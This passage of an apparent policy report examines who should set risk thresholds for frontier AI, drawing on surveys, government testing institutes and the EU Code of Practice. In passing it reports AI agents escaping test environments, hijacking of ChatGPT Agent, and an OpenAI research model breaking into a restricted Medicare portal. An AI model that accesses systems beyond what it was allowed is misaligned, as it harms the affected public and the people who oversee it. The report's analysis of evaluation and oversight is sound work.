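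These gaps are weak evidence at best. The private-sector group contained about 25 people, who did not necessarily work for frontier developers, and comparing two groups on 98 statements will produce some differences by chance. Still, both gaps are in the direction we would expect from the conflict of interest.

### The open consultation

The OECD also invited anyone to answer six open questions on its website between July and October 2024. It advertised the consultation through a blog post, email and LinkedIn. Forty-five people took part, at least three of whom had also answered the expert survey. Twelve participants stressed expert assessment as a way of setting thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation. Many wanted a mix of stakeholders to avoid regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to govern it.

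The consultation's participants were evidently specialists, although Schuett and colleagues describe it as an opportunity for the general public. Participants recommended 79 publications and other resources, and eleven participants named the same technical paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Much of the discussion was about the merits of compute thresholds. The consultation therefore does not show what people with no professional interest in AI think about acceptable risk.

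### What support for panels leaves open

The expert survey is good evidence that people who work on AI policy do not want companies to decide alone, but weaker evidence that they favor panels. The statements about companies alone and governments alone contained the word "solely", while the statement about panels described one that included everyone, so it was easier to agree with. Respondents also did not have to rank the options or consider how much time a panel would take.

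Two-thirds of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Canada. Academics made up a quarter of all respondents, which may help explain why academic institutions ranked first as a source of input and the public last. Some respondents doubted that the public, or even the people most affected, had enough technical knowledge to contribute much. If the researchers had surveyed those groups instead, the order might have been different.

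The survey took place before most companies had published a safety framework. It also had no question about whether thresholds are a good idea, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made thresholds look desirable by default.

Support for a panel does not settle how the panel would reach a decision. Respondents did not clearly favor one way to justify a risk threshold. They gave almost equal, moderate support to expert opinion (0.63), limits borrowed from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). These methods can produce very different limits. Respondents were neutral about using the risks that people already accept in everyday activities such as driving (−0.02).

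The 166 respondents were just as undecided about what a risk threshold should do. A strict rule barring companies from deploying a model that exceeds the threshold received a mean score of 0.00, mainly because current risk estimates are unreliable. Respondents preferred that the company examine the model further (1.49). A panel of these respondents would probably agree that it should set the limit, but disagree about how to derive the limit and whether the limit should be binding.

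Giving companies seats on the panel that sets the limit is also odd if conflicts of interest are the main worry. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, want governments, academics and civil society to determine and oversee the thresholds. They do not count cross-industry bodies as independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all the money. But a panel without the companies would lose much of the technical knowledge that section 1 gave as a reason for including them. Companies could instead give evidence without voting. The OECD survey did not test that arrangement directly, but its results are compatible with it, since respondents welcomed input from companies (1.12) almost as much as they opposed decisions by companies alone.

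### The discussion in Paris

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in early 2025, the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, brought some of these parties together for a discussion. According to the OECD's account, participants came from Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, the EU AI Office, SaferAI, Humane Intelligence (a non-profit that organises public testing of AI), and the nuclear and aviation industries.

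Much of the argument was about whether the limits used in those two industries are a useful model. Some participants repeated the AI industry's objection that frontier AI is too new for such limits, and added that it can serve almost any purpose. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This is a fair answer to the objection about novelty but a weaker one to the objection about generality, since a reactor has one purpose and a limited number of ways to fail.

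Participants agreed that a threshold expresses a value judgement about how safe is safe enough, and that stating it as a probability can hide this. Some worried that the similarity of developers' lists of risks could reflect groupthink, and wanted developers to reassess the lists regularly against a broader range of harms. They called for continuous engagement among governments, developers, civil society, academia and the public.

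The meeting produced no limit and no procedure for setting one. It left several questions open, including how to build consensus between AI experts and others, what effective governance of thresholds would look like, and what should happen when a model crosses one. At the Seoul summit the previous year, 27 nations had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. The Paris participants had no mandate to do that for them, and nobody was obliged to use the input they supplied.

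### How much risk security professionals would accept

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked people to name an acceptable level of risk, which neither the OECD survey nor the Paris discussion did. Their survey, *AI and the Future of National Security*, was for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Most respondents (87 per cent) were serving or had served in the US government.

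One question was how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Another was what level of catastrophic risk society should tolerate in exchange for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI. Together, these questions combine a severity with a probability, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that no company's framework did.

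Respondents came from the same country and had similar careers, but some would accept at least twenty times as much risk as others. The largest group, 35 per cent, set the limit below 1 per cent. Another 26 per cent set it at 5 per cent or more, including 12 per cent who would accept a chance of 20 per cent or higher. A further 24 per cent were too uncertain to give a figure, and the remaining 15 per cent or so chose a limit between 1 and 5 per cent.

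The survey's best-known result is that 61 per cent of respondents thought the actual risk was at or above the limit they would accept. This figure covers only the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, about half the sample. Of these, 45 per cent (25 people) placed their estimate in a higher range than their limit, and 16 per cent (nine people) placed both in the same range. Because the answers were ranges, some of those nine may have thought the risk was slightly lower than their limit. The claim in an appendix heading that most experts put the risk above their own threshold is therefore wrong.

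*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, gives the 61 per cent figure without the number of people it is based on. It also states that 33 per cent of respondents expect AI to escape human control within ten years, but in the survey 33 per cent was the median probability that respondents gave to that outcome.

The sample was not representative even of American security professionals. The institute recruited through its own contacts and their suggestions, which probably favoured people already concerned about AI. The project had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned to prohibit superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. However, the survey closed before several incidents of frontier models breaking out of their test environments became public in July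 and August 2026. Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, expects these incidents would have changed the answers.

The spread of opinion is probably more reliable than the 61 per cent figure. Recruiting people who worry about AI would tend to make the respondents' answers more similar, yet they still disagreed widely.

### What the public has been asked

Public polls have better samples, but they ask about government regulation of AI rather than who should set risk thresholds. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,320 US adults from a panel recruited by probability sampling. The survey was conducted in June and July 2026 and had a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Asked how much the government had done to regulate AI, 68 per cent said "too little", 22 per cent "about the right amount" and 8 per cent "too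 much". Majorities of both Democrats (80 per cent) and Republicans (58 per cent) wanted the government to do more. The overall share answering "too little" had been 65 per cent in the spring, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Many Americans also doubt that the government would regulate AI well. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults from a randomly selected panel in February 2026. The Next Web reported in *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) that 67 per cent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 per cent distrusted companies. According to Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, it asked about confidence in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively" and in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Democrats were keener on regulation than Republicans but had become more sceptical of the government's ability to provide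 it.

These two findings are compatible, because people can think that the government has done too little and also expect it to do the job badly. This may explain why independent experts do well when polls include them as an option. In an earlier Gallup survey, which Vigers and Lall describe in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 72 per cent of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release. Fewer chose the government (48 per cent) or each company (37 per cent). The question was about testing, and independent experts might be less popular as judges of how much risk the country should run.

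In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) addressed the question of authority more directly. In spring 2025 they asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half preferred a multinational or a public-private partnership to the US government or private firms acting alone. This resembles the OECD experts' preference for panels. But operating an AI system is different from setting its risk threshold. Sargent and colleagues also interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, though some respondents may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list.

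None of these polls asked people what level of risk they would accept. Someone who wants more regulation might accept a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe or reject a one-in-a-million chance. Another question in the Gallup survey came closest to posing a trade-off, and 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down. Vigers and Lall note that the poll did not explore which rules people meant. It also did not specify how much slower development would be, so the result shows that most respondents put rules ahead of speed, but not where they would set a limit on risk.

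The polls are more informative about which harms people have in mind. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, 69 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61 per cent on children's safety online and 58 per cent on jobs. Companies' safety frameworks mostly cover other harms. Their list is much closer to that of the security professionals, whose greatest concern was deliberate misuse such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, which 72 per cent ranked among their top three threats. The pollsters did not offer the public weapons as an option, so people may worry about them too. Comparing the harms directly would require asking people to rank them, as the Collective Intelligence Project did for OpenAI in 2023.

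### Turning opinions into a limit

A panel basing a threshold on the security professionals' answers would need a rule for combining them, and the rule could matter as much as the answers. Suppose the proposed limit were 1 per cent. About 41 of every 100 respondents set their own limit at 1 per cent or higher and could accept the proposal, 35 set theirs lower, and 24 were undecided. The proposal would pass by 41 to 35 if the undecided abstained, but would fail if it needed support from more than half of all respondents.

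Other rules for combining the same opinions can produce limits that differ by a factor of four or more. If every member had a veto, the limit would have to be below 1 per cent. If the panel averaged the limits that members gave, the result would be at least 4 per cent, because the few who would accept a risk of 20 per cent or more pull the average up.

The panel would then have to convert its limit into one that a company could apply to a single model, because the survey asked about the risk from all AI until 2050. A 1 per cent chance over that period is roughly 0.04 per cent a year. If, for illustration, 100 models shared this allowance equally, each could add a risk of about one in 240,000 per year. The panel might instead give more to models with large medical benefits, or reserve some of the allowance for models that nobody has built yet. Companies would presumably dispute their shares,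 and countries might too.

Even if people agreed on a share, somebody would still have to turn it into a capability threshold. Participants in Paris said that this step creates uncertainty and that developers handle it differently. The respondents' limits also depended on how much they valued American leadership in AI. People in other countries would bear the risk of a global catastrophe without sharing that benefit, so they might well accept less risk.

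The security professionals in the same survey agreed far more about which uses of AI to prohibit than about what probability of harm to accept. Of these respondents, 96 per cent held that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 per cent that AI should not autonomously control nuclear command systems. Even the least popular ban, on AI in mass surveillance, had 52 per cent support. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that deciding which actions to prohibit may be more urgent than deciding how much risk to accept.

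This would avoid the arithmetic but covers only part of the problem. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons applies to the armed forces that might use a model that way, but it does little to help a developer decide whether to release a general-purpose model that makes a biological attack slightly more likely to succeed.

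## Government testing institutes and their international network

Since late 2023, governments have hired people to test whether particular AI models make attacks more likely to succeed. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both bodies have tested frontier models before release, and have depended on companies agreeing to give them access.

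### How the institutes work

Government institutes get access to models through agreements with the companies that develop them. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the American centre access to their major new models before and after release. The British institute had no legal power at its founding to demand a model or stop a release, so it also arranged access with the companies. The two institutes agreed to work together and began testing some models jointly.

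The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the British procedure after roughly a year of work. Staff examined whether a model could help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, how it might affect individuals and society (by manipulating people's beliefs, for instance), whether it could act autonomously in ways that limit human oversight, and how well its safeguards held up.

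The institutes tested models in several ways. Automated question sets are quick and cover many topics, and another model marks the answers using expert-written rubrics. In agent tests, the model gets tools and must complete a longer task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Experts also red-team the model by hand. In uplift studies, some people attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model's help, while others use existing tools such as a search engine. Uplift studies come closest to measuring p1 − p0 in the invented example of section 1, but they are too slow to run for every danger.

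Because companies release models on tight schedules, the institute planned to sort its tests into three tiers.

| Tier | Methods | Time | When staff use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting | As a first look |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out abilities, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks | When light tests suggest a gain in a worrying ability |
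| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes uplift studies | Several weeks | After a large jump in ability or a worrying standard result |

This saves effort only if the light tests rarely miss a danger, because after a false negative nobody runs the better tests. The institute did not know how often that would happen. It also admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could draw out everything a determined attacker might get from a model. For reasons like these, it did not certify models as safe. It gave companies feedback on their safeguards and told the government what the models could do.

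### A test of OpenAI's o1

In late 2024 OpenAI gave both institutes temporary access to its o1 model before release. Their staff ran separate tests of its abilities in cybersecurity, biology and software development, and compared it with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The American team found that o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, while the best of the earlier models solved 35 per cent. o1 solved every challenge that any of the earlier models had solved, as well as three cryptography challenges that had defeated them all.

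The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before it released o1 on 5 December 2024, and published a joint report on 18 December. The report gave outsiders a measurement by people who had not built the model. But the difference between 45 and 35 per cent was only four challenges (18 against 14), and neither government had said what score would be too high. OpenAI alone decided that the model was fit to release, and the public could not read the evidence until almost two weeks after the release.

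Tests of safeguards have had more visible effects. In 2025 the American centre found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The testers combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent and could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day. But OpenAI had a strong reason to fix flaws that endangered its own customers, and it gave up little by doing so. It is less clear whether a company would postpone a profitable release on an institute's advice, and the o1 test provides no evidence either way.

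### What a government can add

The AI Security Institute argues that state evaluators are uniquely able to use secret intelligence, and that modelling a risk in detail often requires highly sensitive information about possible attackers. This is probably the strongest reason for governments to run some tests themselves, even though outsiders then have to take the results on trust.

Government testers also have nothing to sell, and developers don't pay for their work. They can choose to examine a risk that the developer would rather leave alone. But they are less independent of their own ministers than of developers.

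Governments, unlike other evaluators, can also pass laws. A legislature could make testing compulsory, give an agency the power to stop a release, and set a limit in advance. The British institute took a step towards such a limit when it began to identify its own capability thresholds, aiming to define beforehand which test results would count as crossing each one. If such a threshold had existed in December 2024, readers of the o1 report could have compared the 45 per cent figure with it.

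### Joint tests in many languages

Before most of the institutes existed, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international body in which developers and independent evaluators would divide up the testing of models and coordinate their response to dangerous results. In November 2024, governments instead created a network of public institutes, without companies as members. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

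The network ran its first joint test in the month it was founded, on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. British, American and Singaporean experts led the work, which examined the model's academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and its tendency to invent false statements about a given text.

Singapore's institute then led a larger exercise in 2025 to test whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Testers from Singapore, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards.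 Human reviewers and a language model both judged the answers.

The testers found that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. The automated judge's results differed from those of the human reviewers, and its reliability also varied. An institute with no Telugu speakers would have to trust the automated judge and could not notice its mistakes. The exercise illustrates the dispersed knowledge described in section 1, since Kenya could supply knowledge that members with larger budgets did not have. The participants recommended translations that suit the local culture and clearer instructions for human reviewers.

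The sample is too small to rank the languages precisely. If testers had spread 6,000 prompts evenly over ten languages and five kinds of harm, each combination would have had 120 prompts, so a gap of five percentage points would mean a difference of only six answers.

A further exercise in 2025 tested AI agents. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led the part on cybersecurity. The participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in how the models scored. In all three exercises, the members learned more about testing methods than about the danger of any new model.

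### What the members agree on

Members of the network met in San Diego in late 2025 and then published eight areas of consensus. As the AI Security Institute summarises them, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they develop it, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, and report each evaluation separately. Depending on the test's purpose, they should look for a model's best or ordinary performance. They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, and state how uncertain the results are. Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings, and the tests should account for different languages and cultures.

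These are sensible rules for measurement, and a company's own testers could adopt all of them. If institutes follow them, a government can rely on a test that another government ran, sparing smaller members much work. But the rules cover only how to test and report. The members did not agree on which harms matter most or how much risk is acceptable.

The network's members had not settled whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the ability in question could lead to real harm. The British institute had earlier taken the firm view that nobody can turn test results into an assessment of risk without such a model. Members also had not agreed on what to test first when money and staff are short, or on how much to publish about dangerous abilities. They disagreed about how flexible report templates should be. They accepted that evaluators should test whole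 AI systems, including the tools around a model, but did not yet know the best way to do it.

Britain coordinates the network in 2026 and planned to turn these points into more detailed guidance.

### Changing political priorities

The British institute, the American centre and the network have all dropped "safety" from their names, and the changes were partly substantive. When the British government renamed its institute, it announced that the institute would concentrate on security and crime and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A minister can therefore remove a harm from the list of risks to be evaluated as easily as a company can.

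The American centre has changed more. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the centre's annual budget as $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since. The centre also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

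Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the government could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but if the centre doesn't publish its findings, outsiders can't tell whether officials have changed them.

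National interest can also affect which models an institute tests. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The centre needed no permission because anyone could download the models. It judged them inferior to American models in performance, cost and security. The measurements may well be right, but the Commerce Department had also told the centre to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, so readers in other countries have reason to want a second opinion.

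The US government has also kept its rules for testing secret. On 3 August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the framework to recent breaches of companies by rogue AI agents. Wang (2026) reported the next day, in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures testers would use or the date companies would start. The White House had still not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

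Keeping individual test questions secret makes sense, but hiding the whole framework is harder to justify, because citizens then can't see which abilities their government considers dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that Americans should not have to accept AI outputs on "institutional faith" without evidence they can verify.

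On 29 September 2026 the leading companies signed another voluntary agreement at the White House, promising to police themselves. According to ABC News, the administration has not said how it will monitor whether they do.

### The Medicare breach

A government cannot evaluate a danger it does not know about. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model got into a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible, twelve weeks later, on 10 September.

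Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent had opened public and non-public files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Hollingworth (2026) wrote in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the incident might also have affected three other government systems.

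OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached the records of individual patients. This may be correct, but during those twelve weeks only OpenAI could check. Australian officials did not know that an AI agent had hacked their government, so they could not examine their own logs for signs of it, close the gap it had used, or check whether it had accessed other systems. They also could not consider the incident when judging how likely AI agents were to break into public services. They still did not know about it in August, when the White House finished its framework for testing hacking ability.

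Better tests before release might not have helped, because a research model carried out the intrusion. In its first year, the British institute focused its testing on models that had been released or were about to be. A model that can act on the internet may do damage while its developer is still working on it. Australia's membership in the international network did not help either, because members share evaluation methods but have no published duty to report incidents to one another.

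OpenAI and the Australian government both contributed to the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that show delays and worries inside the government, and the first press reports date from 24 September, two weeks after OpenAI's notice. If companies had a duty to report incidents promptly, governments would need a matching one, or the people whose data is at stake would still find out late.

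### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed making much of this compulsory in the United States. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined five principles for a law. The table follows the fuller account of them in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

| Principle | What the law would do |
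|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess the risk whenever they start training a frontier model or begin to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing | Have government agencies, or organisations they license, test for biological, cyber and other national security risks and for loss of control |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee |
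| Speed limit | Make a company wait before it uses a much more capable model to improve its successors |
| Pacing | Moderate the rate at which abilities advance across the industry |

The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Amodei wants such decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that officials do not act arbitrarily or in secret. The waiting period might last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day period and has delayed training its next model from November to January. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

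He supports a law mainly because voluntary rules fail if a single company ignores them. This is a better argument than asking the public to trust Anthropic, and it applies to Anthropic too, since the company had given up its own promise to pause unilaterally in February.

The proposal would cover two of the gaps that the Medicare breach exposed, because it applies to models that companies use internally and requires companies to disclose serious incidents. But Australia might not have learned of the breach any sooner, because Amodei proposes that companies share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators, and under an American law those regulators would be American.

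The proposal also does not define "unacceptable" risk. Unlike the arrangements described so far, it would transfer the final decision from the company to the government, but someone would still have to set the limit.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argues that assessments and audits are fixed costs that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb, but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. As a hypothetical example, a yearly bill of $5 million would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 50% for one that earns $10 million.

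How serious this is depends on which models the law covers. Sacks objected to a proposed cutoff of 10^25 floating-point operations of training, about a hundredth of what the leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Lawmakers could meet much of his objection by raising the cutoff, but the law would then miss some dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A law could use compute only as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. It could then reserve expensive tests for models that do badly on cheap ones, much as the British institute's tiers do.

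Sacks had made an earlier version of the charge in August, when he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American state offices that license drivers. In *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, Kahn (2026) replied that licensing does not necessarily lead to capture and that many industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true, but it shows only that capture is avoidable. Anthropic's request for a power that could block its own models is better evidence against the charge, since a company that merely wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to make it.

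People who want strict regulation also have doubts about Anthropic's part in writing the rules. In October a draft bill by the company leaked, and safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is closer to the usual meaning of regulatory capture than Sacks's complaint is, because the company was drafting limits on the authority that would oversee it. It also shows the value of letting outsiders read a draft early, although they saw this one only because it leaked.

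Karpf had criticised Amodei's earlier essay of September on similar grounds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself at all. Sacks reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), where he describes fears about AI as "becoming a panic" and leaves safety to the developers. That would avoid the cost to small firms, but it would leave the choice of harms, tests and limits with the companies whose influence he objects to.

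Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Even if a law passed, private organisations licensed by the government would probably do most of the compulsory testing unless Congress gave CAISSI far more than $10 million a year. Few of these organisations can do the testing without the developers' help.

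## The drafting of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, while American lawmakers are still arguing over a federal law. The Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are harms large enough to affect the EU as a whole. It gives little detail about how to do this, so a code of practice supplies it. About 1,000 people had some part in drafting the code.

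### Who took part

The European Commission, the EU's executive, organised the drafting through its AI Office, the department responsible for general-purpose AI. The office invited participants on 30 July 2024. According to the Commission, nearly 1,000 attended the online opening meeting on 30 September. They included developers of general-purpose models, companies that build products on them, civil society groups, academics and independent experts. Ordinary citizens had no category of their own, so civil society groups had to speak for them.

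The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. The chairs then wrote three drafts and a final text.

| Date | Stage | How participants could respond |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Opening meeting | Through a consultation that drew nearly 430 submissions |
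| 14 November 2024 | First draft | In writing until 28 November, and in meetings from 18 November |
| December 2024 | Second draft | In writing and in meetings |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | In writing until 30 March |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text | No further comments |

The European Commission reports that participants in the November meetings could give feedback orally, ask the chairs questions and answer the chairs' questions through interactive polls. If 1,000 people had divided evenly among the four groups and each meeting had lasted two hours, each person would have had less than half a minute to speak. Most participants therefore had to rely on their written comments.

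### Who held the pen and who decided

Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, and nine of them wrote the Safety and Security chapter, the part that matters most for frontier AI (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The 1,000 participants gave input but had no vote. The process resembled the stakeholder panels that experts favoured in the OECD survey, except that the stakeholders did not make the decisions.

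The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, made the final decision, approving the Code in August 2025. The Commission had also chosen the people who wrote the Code and would later enforce the AI Act, the law it is based on.

Because the Code is voluntary, each developer could refuse to sign it. Other participants lacked this power, and a civil society group could only threaten to complain. A code that no leading developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission, and the chairs must have known this when they read the companies' comments.

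### Criteria for accepting a risk

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) was light in detail, by the chairs' own account. Its drafting principles suggested "if-then" requirements, under which a company that found a given capability in its model would have to adopt given safeguards. For a severe risk, the company would have to act to reduce it or demonstrate robustly that the harm was extremely unlikely. A separate measure covered decisions on whether to develop and deploy a model.

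The final text turned these ideas into a procedure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a company must sort systemic risks into measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities and define in advance which tiers are acceptable. It then compares the model's estimated risks with those criteria, and should release the model only if every systemic risk is acceptable.

Under the Code, the company still chooses how much risk it will accept. In the invented example of section 1, the Code would require the company to set its limit before seeing the test results, but would not specify whether that limit should be 0.1 or 0.01 added attacks a year. Two companies with equally dangerous models could both follow the Code and reach opposite decisions. Setting the limit first is still an improvement on most of the companies' own frameworks.

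It is hard to tell who asked for this arrangement. The industry wanted thresholds based on capabilities, as the Frontier Model Forum's papers show. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had recommended them too, and one of its three authors, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair of the working group on governance. He and his fellow chairs could have chosen capability-based tiers without any lobbying. The companies gained more obviously from being left to set the level of risk themselves, though regulators who had never set such a limit may also have been glad to avoid doing so.

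### Independent evaluators

The first draft had a measure on "independent expert systemic risk and mitigation assessments". The final duty covers only model evaluations and leaves the wider judgement about the risk to the company.

The final text also has two exceptions to the requirement for outside evaluators. A company can do without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full assessment, or if the company has searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

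Both exceptions have a practical justification. Repeating every test for a slightly altered model would waste the time of the few people able to run them, and requiring companies to hire evaluators when none exist would keep models off the market without improving safety. But the company makes the first judgement in each case, including whether a new model is as safe as an old one, which is one of the things an independent evaluator would check.

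The exception for a failed search also depends on who counts as qualified. In July 2026 the AI Office discussed this with experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to test for systemic risk, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

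If the AI Office sets a low standard for evaluators, companies can hire ones who depend on them. But if the standard is strict, few organisations will qualify, and more companies will be able to report that they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Public money for evaluators would ease this trade-off by allowing more organisations to meet a strict standard.

### The list of risks

The first draft listed six types of systemic risk for companies to use as a basis for their assessments: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of models to automate AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. It described the list as open to change.

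The third draft of the Code moved discrimination to a list of optional risks. The final text requires every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model to assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they judge for themselves whether their model poses any.

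Civil society groups objected to the removal of discrimination from the list of risks, because a company is unlikely to search hard for a risk that would bring it more work. One argument for the shorter list is that a systemic risk must come from the special abilities of the most advanced models, whereas a simple program can discriminate in hiring. The counter-argument is that one model used by thousands of employers can repeat a bias on a scale that no simple program has reached.

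The final list departs from company preferences on at least one risk. In 2025, OpenAI decided to handle persuasion outside its safety framework. A few months later, it signed the Code and thereby agreed to assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.

### The dispute over access

The European Commission announced in 2024 that it would invite developers to separate workshops with the chairs at each stage of the drafting, in addition to the meetings open to everyone. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, investigated the effects through interviews and lobbying papers. Euronews (2025) reported their conclusion that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules.

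Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. The American government's mission in Brussels also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code.

In a related complaint, campaigners alleged that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. In June 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the campaigners were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions.

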